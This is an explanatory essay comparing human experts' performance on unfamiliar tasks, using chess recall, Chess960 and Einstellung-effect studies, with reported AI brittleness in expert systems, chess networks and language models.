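# Human experts outside their domain as a baseline for judging AI brittleness

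## Brittleness, and why human experts serve as the yardstick

Brittleness is a large drop in performance when a task changes but remains solvable. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for systems that do well on familiar problems but fail when the problems change. For example, a fast typist slows down sharply after switching from an English keyboard to a French one, which has the same letters but puts a few of them in different places. The definition requires that the task remain solvable because a slowdown on a keyboard with half its keys missing would not be the typist's fault.

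People who call AI brittle are usually comparing it to a standard, often the human expert, who supposedly copes with unusual cases. How well experts cope is an empirical question. If their performance drops only slightly on such cases, brittleness separates AI from human skill. If it drops a lot, brittleness may be a normal result of specialisation, and AI would differ only in how much its performance drops or how it fails.

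### What a person or a machine has learned from

The training distribution is the range of cases a system or a person has learned from, and how often each kind occurred. Someone who learned to drive in Los Angeles has spent thousands of hours on dry roads, a few on wet ones and none on ice. A case is out-of-distribution when it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it, as the first frozen road is for that driver. The boundary is hard to draw for people because nobody records everything a person has seen.

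Many of the AI systems now in dispute are language models, programs that compute how likely each possible fragment of text is to come next in a given text. A language model writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Much of the material that language models learn from is in files that their developers could in principle search, though outsiders rarely can.

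### How to tell an expert

An expert, for a comparison of this kind, is a person whose performance in a field is reliably far above average. Chess offers an unusually good measure, since every game has a clear result. Its rating system, which bears the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the gap between two players' ratings into a prediction:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

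A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. A grandmaster must have reached a rating of 2500, while many club players are rated around 1500.

Most fields have nothing like this, so researchers often use standard deviations instead. A standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above average outscores about 84% of the group, and a person two above outscores about 98%. The choice of group makes a large difference. An average cardiologist would score far above the general public's average at reading heart traces.

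### The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

The contrast between brittle machines and flexible experts goes back at least to expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge, typically as if/then rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed that these programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes one example, Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one compound, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures, and successive layers of chemical knowledge reduced them to one.

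MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program, five Stanford faculty members in infectious diseases, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. One faculty member scored 42.5%, below the 45% of the resident (a doctor still in training), which is a good reason to measure expertise rather than infer it from a title. Ten cases is a small sample. More importantly, all ten were meningitis, so the study tested the program and the doctors only within their domain.

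Evidence of how expert systems performed outside their domains came mainly from examples. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. His main example was MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. McCarthy wrote that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died long before.

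The mistake follows from how MYCIN worked. Each rule had a pattern and an action, and the program carried out the action when the pattern matched the facts in its database. Those facts could concern bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but not illness or death, so no rule could allow for a patient who dies before the drug takes effect. MYCIN failed much more safely when it had no entry for a bacterium, because it then returned the message "unrecognized response".

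McCarthy's human standard was the common sense of more or less any adult, and he assumed that the physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. Surely most would, but medical schools teach cholera. The example therefore compares a physician working within their training to a program working outside its own, so it cannot show how physicians do on problems they were not trained for.

*Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* gives a starker example, in which MYCIN responds to a request for help with a broken bicycle by naming the kind of meningitis the bicycle most probably has. No meningitis specialist would do that, though the specialist may also be unable to fix the bicycle. Not knowing the answer and not noticing that the question is outside one's field are different failings, so a fair comparison has to test them separately.

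The computer scientist Douglas Lenat went further and proposed a reason why people should fail more gently. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that when expert knowledge no longer applies, people fall back on increasingly general knowledge, though reluctantly, because it is less powerful. People also borrow by analogy, as when a doctor who is stuck thinks of the disease as an enemy to contain. The CYC project aimed to give a computer the same knowledge to fall back on by building a huge store of everyday knowledge. As evidence about people, Lenat and colleagues cited Thomas Edison's notes, in which most inventions began as analogues of earlier ones, and the reader's own introspection. They admitted that it was difficult to present an example that did not look contrived.

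Two years later Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau that drops steeply at the edge of the system's knowledge. People have the same difficulty, they wrote, "but their plateau is much broader and their fall is more graceful". Their example was an engineer with a faulty circuit of an unfamiliar make. The engineer can use general electronics, handbook data on the components and experience with the manufacturer's other products. The engineer can also think of the current as water and look for leaks, and can finally switch the circuit off and on or hit it.

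This list of things to try is believable, but it comes with no figure for how often an engineer who tries them finds the fault. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the value of breadth a hypothesis rather than a principle because they had less hard evidence for it than for the value of specific knowledge. Their evidence came from the limits of programs. For instance, a program needs a good deal of knowledge about statues and air travel to work out who is flying in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York".

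By the end of the 1980s, critics required expert systems to match this picture of human experts. Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, reported that people often dismissed the first generation of expert systems as unable to degrade gracefully, handle novel problems or detect their own limits. Human experts could supposedly do all three, a claim McCarthy and Lenat had supported with imagined examples of doctors and engineers.

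### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The argument is now about whether human intelligence is general at all. In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quoted these remarks and his favourite example, chess. He thinks humans are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves.

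LeCun also co-authored a fuller statement of this view, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that "human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way". In its account, evolution shaped people for the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy to us but is hard for machines, while chess feels hard to us but is easy for machines. The paper describes Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, as "good at chess with respect to human performance levels", but a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult to write.

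The Carlsen argument counts against the idea that humans set an absolute standard of skill. It is less relevant to brittleness than it seems, because it compares Carlsen with an engine under the normal rules of chess. We cannot infer from the gap between Carlsen and the best engine how much worse he would play if the rules changed.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general", but granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the "target distribution" it is learning. He argued that a general architecture, given enough time, memory and data, can learn anything computable by a Turing machine, an idealised model of a computer. He also found it incredible what Carlsen can do with a brain that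 evolved for hunting and gathering.

In this reply, Hassabis wrote that "the human brain (and AI foundation models)", the latter being the broad class that includes large language models, are approximate Turing machines. He treated people and present AI alike on this theoretical point, so the reply doesn't support the view that people are general in a way that AI is not. His other statements give that view more support. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. In an earlier interview, he had described models as very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, which comes close to a complaint about brittleness. His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's Gemini models, takes a middle position. According to The Decoder, he thinks the models' reasoning keeps getting more general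 but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to the Turing-machine point that even if the brain were approximately such a machine, which they don't think is obvious, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Other critics of LeCun think his standard for generality is too high. Fast Company (2025) summed up their objection as saying that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially when compared with a machine that excels at one task, such as a pocket calculator.

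The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that a finite learner specialises around what it has learned from. They disagree about whether "general" should describe performance across all possible tasks or a capacity to learn new ones. Settling this disagreement would not establish how much of an expert's skill survives a given change. Measuring how much survives requires scores from before and after the change, and a way to calculate the loss from them.

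### Three ways to measure a loss

The plainest measure is the number of raw points lost, the score before the change minus the score after it. Its weakness is that a drop of ten points may wipe out one performer's whole skill and barely touch another's. The relative drop corrects for this by asking what share of the performer's advantage over an untrained person has gone:

relative drop = (score before − score after) / (score before − untrained score)

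A result of 0 means the performer has kept the whole advantage, and 1 means none of it is left. The formula assumes that the change does not affect an untrained person's score, an assumption the experimenter should check.

The skill equivalent of a reduced performance is the lower skill level at which people normally perform that well. If a change makes a chess player rated 2400 play as a player rated 2000 normally does, the loss is 400 rating points. A doctor who falls from two standard deviations above the average to one has lost one standard deviation. This makes losses in different fields easier to compare, but it requires data on how people at many skill levels normally perform.

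The measures can give different answers about who has lost more, though the two in this example give the same one. Suppose a change takes an expert from 99% correct to 90%, and a novice from 60% to 45%. The novice loses more points, 15 against the expert's 9. If an untrained person scores 30%, the novice also has the larger relative drop, losing 15 of 30 points of advantage (50%), while the expert loses 9 of 69 (13%).

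The comparison reverses when measured in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The expert's odds fall from 99 to 9, a factor of 11, while the novice's fall from 1.5 to about 0.82, a factor of about 1.8. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds by ten. If the percentages were scores against one fixed opponent, the expert would have dropped about 417 rating points and the novice about 105.

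| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 99% → 90% | 60% → 45% |
| Raw points lost | 9 | 15 |
| Relative drop (untrained score 30%) | 13% | 50% |
| Odds before and after | 99 → 9 | 1.5 → 0.82 |
| Factor by which the odds fall | 11 | about 1.8 |
| Loss on a chess-style scale | about 417 points | about 105 points |

All of these figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the question. If a hospital is counting wrong diagnoses, it should look at percentage points, because the change adds 15 errors per hundred cases for the novice and 9 for the expert. The odds matter more if the hospital lets the expert work unchecked because the expert is almost never wrong. The expert's error rate has risen from one case in a hundred to one in ten, while the novice's has risen by less than half.

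The finding that a change "harmed experts more" therefore means little unless we know the scale. It also does not mean that the experts ended up worse than the novices. On the odds scale, this expert lost far more than the novice but still gets twice as many answers right.

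## What chess masters remember, and what is left on random positions

Part of a chess master's skill is memory for positions. Psychologists have measured many times how much of that memory remains when they make the positions unfamiliar by placing the pieces at random.

### The recall task

In a typical experiment, a player studies a position from a real game, with 20 or more pieces on the board, for about five seconds and then rebuilds it from memory on an empty board. The score is the number of pieces on the right squares. The player then does the same with random positions, which most experimenters make by moving each piece of a game position to a randomly chosen square. The pieces and the viewing time stay the same, so a lower score should come from the arrangement.

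The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot started this line of research in the 1940s. His work remains a milestone according to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, although critics object to his small sample, statistics and choice of participants.

William Chase and Herbert Simon made the comparison with random boards famous in 1973. They tested only three people: a master, an intermediate player and a novice. The master was far better than the others at rebuilding game positions. On random boards, the novice placed 3.0 pieces correctly on average, the intermediate player 2.5 and the master 2.0. This result entered textbooks as evidence that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is random, but a single master is weak support for such a general conclusion.

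### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon explained the master's memory by chunking. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that a player remembers as one unit. Through years of play and study, strong players store a very large number of chunks in long-term memory. When pieces on the board match a chunk, the player has to keep only a label for it in mind and can turn the label back into pieces when rebuilding the position. A king behind three pawns is one item for a master and four for a novice. On this theory, storing a new chunk takes about eight to ten seconds, so a player who sees the board for five seconds must rely on chunks learned earlier.

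Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet later extended this into template theory. In their account, chunks that a player meets very often grow into templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary from game to game. A template for a common opening might fix most of the pawns and leave open where a bishop stands. The player can fill in a slot quickly, without learning a new pattern.

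Random placement makes nearly all of this knowledge useless. One of the most common patterns in chess is White's king on its usual square after castling, behind three unmoved pawns. If all eight white pawns are on the board and every piece lands on a random square, this pattern appears about once in 45,000 boards, and the three pawns alone appear about once in 744. Templates are larger, so they almost never appear. But someone who knows thousands of small patterns will still find one by luck more often than someone who knows a few dozen, so the theory predicts that masters will keep a small advantage.

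Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, counted the chunks people recalled. Rated players averaged 2.74 chunks on game positions and 1.30 on random ones. People who did not play chess averaged 1.02 and 0.98, so randomizing the positions barely affected them, as the formula for the relative drop assumes. For the rated players, the formula gives a drop of about 84%.

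### The advantage that remains

Stronger chess players remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, a difference the popular version of the result leaves out. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one master. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand times.

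Most of the experiments had too few participants to detect such a small effect. Players rated 400 points higher recalled roughly one more piece on random boards and about five more on game positions. Random placement therefore removes about four fifths of the stronger player's advantage, close to the figure from Gong and colleagues' chunk counts.

Stronger players' advantage on random positions does not seem to come from guessing more often. Gobet and Simon counted the pieces that players put on wrong squares, which should increase with guessing. In one experiment, after a five-second look at random boards, masters made 1.0 such errors on average, while the two weaker groups made 3.1 and 3.4, though the difference was not statistically significant. Gobet and Simon thought that masters' better knowledge of the empty board might contribute to the advantage. Masters are faster or more accurate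 than novices at saying whether a named square is light or dark, for example, and this could help them place pieces that form no familiar pattern. Gobet and Simon tested more directly the explanation that familiar chunks occur in random positions by chance, using a computer simulation that learned chunks from game positions. Its recall of random positions rose as it learned more chunks.

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, examined whether the same is true outside chess. They found 55 experiments with scrambled material, including computer programs with the lines out of order, random bridge hands and shuffled musical notes. Experts did better than novices in 49 of them. Across the 28 samples that reported enough data, the average correlation between skill and recall was .41. Squaring this gives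 the share of variation in recall associated with skill, about 17%.

The true correlation is probably lower. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and when Sala and Gobet corrected for this the estimate fell to .29. It also varied between fields:

| Field | Samples | Correlation of skill with recall of random material |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | .69 |
| Games | 11 | .42 |
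| Programming | 6 | .36 |
| Sports | 3 | .30 (not statistically significant) |
| Other | 3 | .24 (not statistically significant) |

Sala and Gobet attribute the music results to material that was not very random. In some of the experiments, people had to recall five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, so familiar patterns were much more likely to appear by chance than with 25 pieces on 64 squares. This explanation fits the chunking theory well. They also considered whether experts might have better short-term memory in general, but thought this unlikely because the experts were often older than the novices and short-term memory declines with age.

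Older evidence supports this. In 1927 the Russian psychologists Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik tested some of the best chess players in the world. The masters did better than non-players only on tests that involved chess material. The effects of memory training can be just as narrow. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained one person whose memory for digits improved greatly while his memory for letters did not.

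The masters' loss on random boards may not count as brittleness, because the definition used here requires the changed task to remain solvable, and nobody can take in a whole random board in five seconds. Even the best group in Gobet and Simon's collection averaged only 8.4 pieces. A random board also contains more information than a game position, because in a game the place of one piece helps predict where the others are. The experiments are strong evidence that masters' memory depends on familiar arrangements, but weaker evidence that masters fail at something they should be able to do.

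### Choosing a move, and Chess960

The memory task also differs from playing chess, where players choose moves with the board in front of them and usually have more than five seconds to think. De Groot had players think aloud while they looked for the best move, and found that grandmasters mentioned about as many moves as weaker experts did but settled on better ones sooner. A master who forgets most of a random board might still play it much better than a club player, because the master can calculate. Losing four fifths of an advantage in memory therefore can't be converted into lost rating points.

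Chess960 comes closer to a test of play. The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed this form of chess, also known as Fischer random or Freestyle chess, in 1996. The pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides, but they move as usual and the aim of the game does not change. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible starting positions, including the standard one.

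Shuffling the pieces takes away the openings that players have memorised. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, estimated how long players stay within known openings. The average was 14.3 half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side) for players rated around 1720 and 18.0 for masters rated around 2290. Masters therefore lose only about two more moves a side than club players. At the very top, the first 15 to 20 moves often follow lines that players have analysed before, according to Barthelemy (2025) in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*.

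Barthelemy used a chess program to estimate how hard it is to find the best moves from each of the 960 starting positions in Chess960, based on how much better the best move is than the next best. The normal starting position was about average in difficulty. This makes Chess960 useful for studying brittleness, because if a player chose worse opening moves across the shuffled starts, we could not easily attribute this to harder positions, as we can with randomly scattered pieces.

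There seems to be no published study of how much worse the same people play from the shuffled starting positions of Chess960. The chess column *good keymer* in The Spectator reports that even elite players have to think deeply about the first few moves. This is believable from someone who follows the game, but it concerns time rather than quality of play. Chess960 ratings wouldn't measure the drop either, because they compare players with one another. If everyone played 200 points worse from a shuffled start, nobody's rating would show it. Measuring the drop would require an opponent that the shuffle does not affect, or a chess program to score the moves.

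### Chess networks on unfamiliar boards

AI researchers have made similar measurements on neural networks, the type of program behind language models. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to choose moves without searching ahead. One small network was rated 2054 in fast games of normal chess on the website Lichess, but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. This looks like a loss of about 500 points, though the two ratings come from different pools of opponents.

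Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger network of this kind on more than 500 million positions. They set aside for testing every position that could arise only after a pawn had turned into another piece, such as a board with three white queens. The network always made legal moves on familiar kinds of positions. It made legal moves about 96% of the time on shuffled starting positions and 90% of the time on boards with as many as 15 white knights. But its moves on the knight boards were very poor, matching the first choice of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, 2% of the time.

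The network then played full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It rated about 105 points above its opponents' average in normal chess and about 132 below it in Chess960, a loss of nearly 240 points. Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way from any start, so it is close to the unaffected opponent a fair test needs. Full-strength Stockfish had already played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game, so the loss comes from the unusual positions that follow a shuffled start, not from the opening moves.

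On Lichess, where the network played both people and programs, it was rated 1550 in normal chess and 1571 in Chess960, so it appeared to lose no strength. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents also rely on remembered patterns and openings, and so get worse along with the network. If they are right, the steady rating is indirect evidence that ordinary players lose a couple of hundred points in Chess960. I would not put much weight on it, since nobody controlled who played the network, and the people who choose Chess960 may be stronger. The network's rating put it above 48.5% of players in normal chess, but its higher Chess960 rating put it above only 42.9%.

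### Language models on unfamiliar boards

The training text of general-purpose language models includes a lot of chess, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly which positions. So Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions that differed in how closely they resembled known games. The first set consisted of openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games. For the second, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position. For the third, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, much as in the recall experiments. The models received each position as a line of text and had to give the best move.

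Illegal moves became much more common as the positions became less familiar:

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, least reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, least reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The models' legal moves got worse too. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to score how much each move harmed the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 9 hundredths per move in known openings, 70 after random moves, and 186 with randomly placed pieces. With the least reasoning, neither GPT-5 nor the two older GPT models did better on randomly placed pieces than a program that picks legal moves at random.

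The illegal moves are less striking than they look in the table. In 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, the side to move was in check, meaning it had to answer an attack on its king at once. This was true of only 0.4% of the known openings. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with check and 0.9% of those without, so nearly all of its illegal moves were failures to respond properly to check. Other models made illegal moves more often even without check. Claude's rate is also partly due to a limit on answer length, which cut off 200 of its answers in the random set. Excluding those, its rate was 54.3%.

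The quality of the moves is harder to interpret because the random positions may be more difficult. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that learned by playing itself. Its average loss rose about 14-fold, from about 4 hundredths of a pawn in its best set to 54 in its worst. GPT-5's loss, with illegal moves counted as lost games, grew about 25-fold. The gap between the two increases is a better sign of brittleness than GPT-5's raw decline, and it is much smaller. The newest model in the study is from February 2026, so later models may do better.

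In a small experiment reported in *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a network on 13.3 million positions from chess puzzles, and it found the right move in 81.7% of new checkmate puzzle positions. A network of the same design, trained only on positions from games between chess programs, found it in 2.2%. The second network learned from only about 55,000 positions, so the amount of training may explain most of the difference, and the result does not establish that skill at games fails to carry over to puzzles.

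### Whether the human and AI tests match

The human recall experiments and the AI tests measure different things. A player in a recall experiment sees the board briefly and must rebuild it without looking. A language model has the whole position in its input while it works out a move, so it doesn't need to remember it. Both kinds of test compare familiar with unfamiliar arrangements, and both people and models do much worse on the unfamiliar ones, but we can't tell from these results whether people or models lose more.

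Illegal moves are the best case for a real difference. Pleiss and colleagues argue that a person who knows the rules would play more slowly on a strange board but would not break the rules more often. They cite an experiment in which Reingold and Sheridan (2023) replaced chess symbols with letters and asked people to spot a certain kind of check. Both novices and experts took longer, but they made errors less than 1% of the time. The argument is plausible to anyone who has played chess, but the experiment changed how the pieces looked, and its task was much simpler than choosing a move on a crowded random board.

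Giving people the same 1,500 positions would be a much better test, and Pleiss and colleagues list a human comparison as a next step. The players would need to keep the board in view and have plenty of time. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning generated about five times as much text for the randomly placed pieces as for the known openings, so a person with a fixed few seconds per move would be unfairly disadvantaged.

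## When a familiar solution hides a better one

Scrambling a chessboard removes the patterns a master knows. Experts can also fail when a pattern they know is still there, because it brings a familiar solution to mind and they miss a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set or attitude. Testing for this effect is a fairer test of brittleness than asking experts to recall random boards, because experimenters can check that the expert is able to find the better solution.

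### Luchins's water jugs

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Each puzzle describes three jugs of known size and asks for an exact amount. In an example from Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then use it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice:

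127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins began with five puzzles that could all be solved by the same method, then gave two that could also be solved by a much shorter one. With jugs of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, the old method works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but so does adding 15 and 3. Over 80% of the participants missed the shorter method, according to *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008).

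Reusing a method that works isn't much of a failure on its own, since people still get the right answer and save themselves the trouble of looking for another method. The next puzzle was more revealing because only the short method solved it. For example, with jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the old method gives 42, while taking 3 from 28 gives the answer at once. On this type of puzzle, 64% of the participants failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the five practice puzzles. The control group's results show that the puzzle was solvable, so the drop in success from 95% to 36%, caused by a few minutes of practice, is brittleness in the sense used here.

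More practice with a familiar solution seems to make people less likely to find a better one. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice puzzles and found that their flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. This trend may not extend to experts with thousands of hours of practice, because a chess master has learned a great many methods, while someone who has solved 40 puzzles in the same way has learned only one.

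### The smothered mate

In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted the water-jug design to chess. The familiar solution in his version was the smothered mate, a trick coaches teach young players. The attacker gives up the queen, the strongest piece, to lure an enemy piece onto the square the king needs to escape. A knight then wins the game with checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot stop.

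Saariluoma showed 12 chess players four positions that they could win with a smothered mate, then one that they could win with a smothered mate or in either of two shorter ways. All but a master and a grandmaster missed both shorter wins. The players then practised one of the shorter wins. When they saw the same position again, they used the win they had practised and missed the other.

He also gave six players positions with a familiar solution and a better one, and they chose the better one 11% of the time. Six other players of matching strength saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the better solution 69% of the time.

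Bilalić and colleagues point out that Saariluoma had told his players to find checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look for anything better. Most of his players were also not very strong. Bilalić's team therefore tested 34 experts, gave them unlimited time and asked for the shortest win. The team left out the practice positions because strong players already know the smothered mate.

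Their two-solution board allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three. The one-solution board was the same except that one black bishop stood on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win. Experts who missed the three-move win on the two-solution board then tried the one-solution board. Twenty-four weaker players tried only the one-solution board.

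| Players | Average rating | Number | Found the three-move win on the two-solution board | Found it on the one-solution board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A club players | 1895 | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B club players | 1677 | 8 | – | 13% |
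| Class C club players | 1506 | 8 | – | 0% |

All 23 experts who missed the three-move win found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible, so they had the skill to see it. The size of the effect surprised other strong players, who had expected most Masters to find the three-move win even when both solutions were on the board.

Bilalić and colleagues expressed the loss in terms of playing strength. International Masters did about as well on the two-solution board as Class A players did on the one-solution board (50% and 63%), and Masters did about as well as Class B players (18% and 13%). Candidate Masters matched Class C players at 0%. The groups in each pair are about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, apart. A player normally scores about 3% against an opponent rated 600 points higher.

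This first estimate is rough, since the 50% is three players out of six and the 13% is one out of eight. We can learn very little from the tie at 0%, because complete beginners would also have scored 0%.

A second experiment gives better support for the same figure. Bilalić and colleagues asked 36 other experts for the best move in several positions, with five minutes for each. In four of the positions, the better move was fairly hard to find:

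| Experts with the familiar solution present | Success | Weaker players without it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters and grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

A loss of three standard deviations is very large, but it applies to positions that the experimenters chose in order to cause it. The weaker players in the comparison also had an easier task, because their positions lacked the distracting familiar solution. Experts still did better than weaker players on the same board. Bilalić and colleagues showed the smothered-mate position with both solutions to some players below Candidate Master level, and all of them missed the shorter win.

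Missing the better solution often made little practical difference, too. A checkmate in five moves wins the game just as surely as one in three. However, in one position from the second experiment, the familiar move led to a forced loss. Only 13% of the Candidate Masters found the better move, compared with 75% of the International Masters and grandmasters.

### Does more expertise mean more rigidity?

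In both chess experiments, stronger players were more likely to find the better solution. Each additional 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the shorter win by 3.67 in the smothered-mate experiment and the odds of finding the best move by 1.82 in the second. By contrast, some psychologists have argued that experts become more rigid as they gain experience. Robert Sternberg, for example, wrote in 1996 that experts can become so entrenched in one way of doing things that they struggle to see others.

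All six grandmasters found the shorter win, but six is too few to show that grandmasters are immune. The curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to all the experts' results gives a typical grandmaster a 64% chance of finding it. The difficulty of the better solution also matters. In the one easier position in the second experiment, every expert found the best move, but some club players still chose the familiar one. It seems players at every level can miss a better solution if it is hard enough for them.

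Other studies appear to support Sternberg. In one, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. In another, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles designed to make them think of baseball. Bridge experts also had trouble when researchers changed the rules. Bilalić and colleagues reply that these studies tested people outside the domain of their expertise. For example, carrying drinks does not make someone an expert on tilted containers. A more controlled repeat of the drinks study found the opposite result.

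Their reply counts against the claim that experts are rigid within their own field. It is less useful for judging brittleness, which also concerns performance just outside the field. A bartender who misjudges a tilted glass would be a good example of a skill that fails to transfer, but the original result did not hold up.

The strongest players may have resisted the familiar solution because they knew more. International Masters and grandmasters saw the best move immediately in half of the hard positions in the second experiment, compared with 9% for Candidate Masters. A pattern that is rare for a Candidate Master may be fairly common in a grandmaster's training distribution. If so, we can't tell from these results how well a grandmaster would cope with a position as unusual for them as these were for the Candidate Masters.

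International Masters and grandmasters kept their advantage when they did not think of the best move at once. In three of the four hard positions, those who started with another move still found the best one 11 times out of 12, compared with 11 times out of 32 for Candidate Masters.

Bilalić and colleagues tried to even out differences in knowledge by testing 12 specialists in the same opening. In the first of three positions, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop on a different square spoiled the plan, as all the specialists knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved and the plan worked again. Everyone solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, but none of the other seven players did. The players who missed it went wrong by applying a correct lesson about when the plan fails to a position where it no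 longer held. Even here, Bilalić and colleagues think the grandmasters succeeded partly because they could judge the position more accurately, an ability that also comes from knowledge.

### Where the players looked

The experts who missed the shorter win all looked for something better after noticing the smothered mate. They typically searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as the players who succeeded, so a lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why they missed it.

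However, these searches were much shorter than the time it takes to find the win. On the one-solution board, International Masters needed an average of 23 seconds to find the same three-move win, Masters 44 seconds and Candidate Masters 120 seconds. There was no time limit, so they could have searched this long on the two-solution board too. The effect may partly occur because people stop searching too early once they have an answer that works.

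In another experiment by the same team, chess experts said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar solution. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, followed this up by asking 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating) to choose the best move in positions that resembled a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board. The checkmate did not quite work, and the best move was elsewhere on the board.

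In one of the positions, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it, and they kept looking at the corner where it would be played. The nine experts who found a better move started by looking at the same corner but gradually looked away.

In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. Every expert and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a bad move signals to players that they need to keep searching, while a fairly good move does not. This would also explain why Luchins's participants kept using the long method when it worked, but not why so many of them failed when it stopped working, since a wrong total is a clear signal to keep searching.

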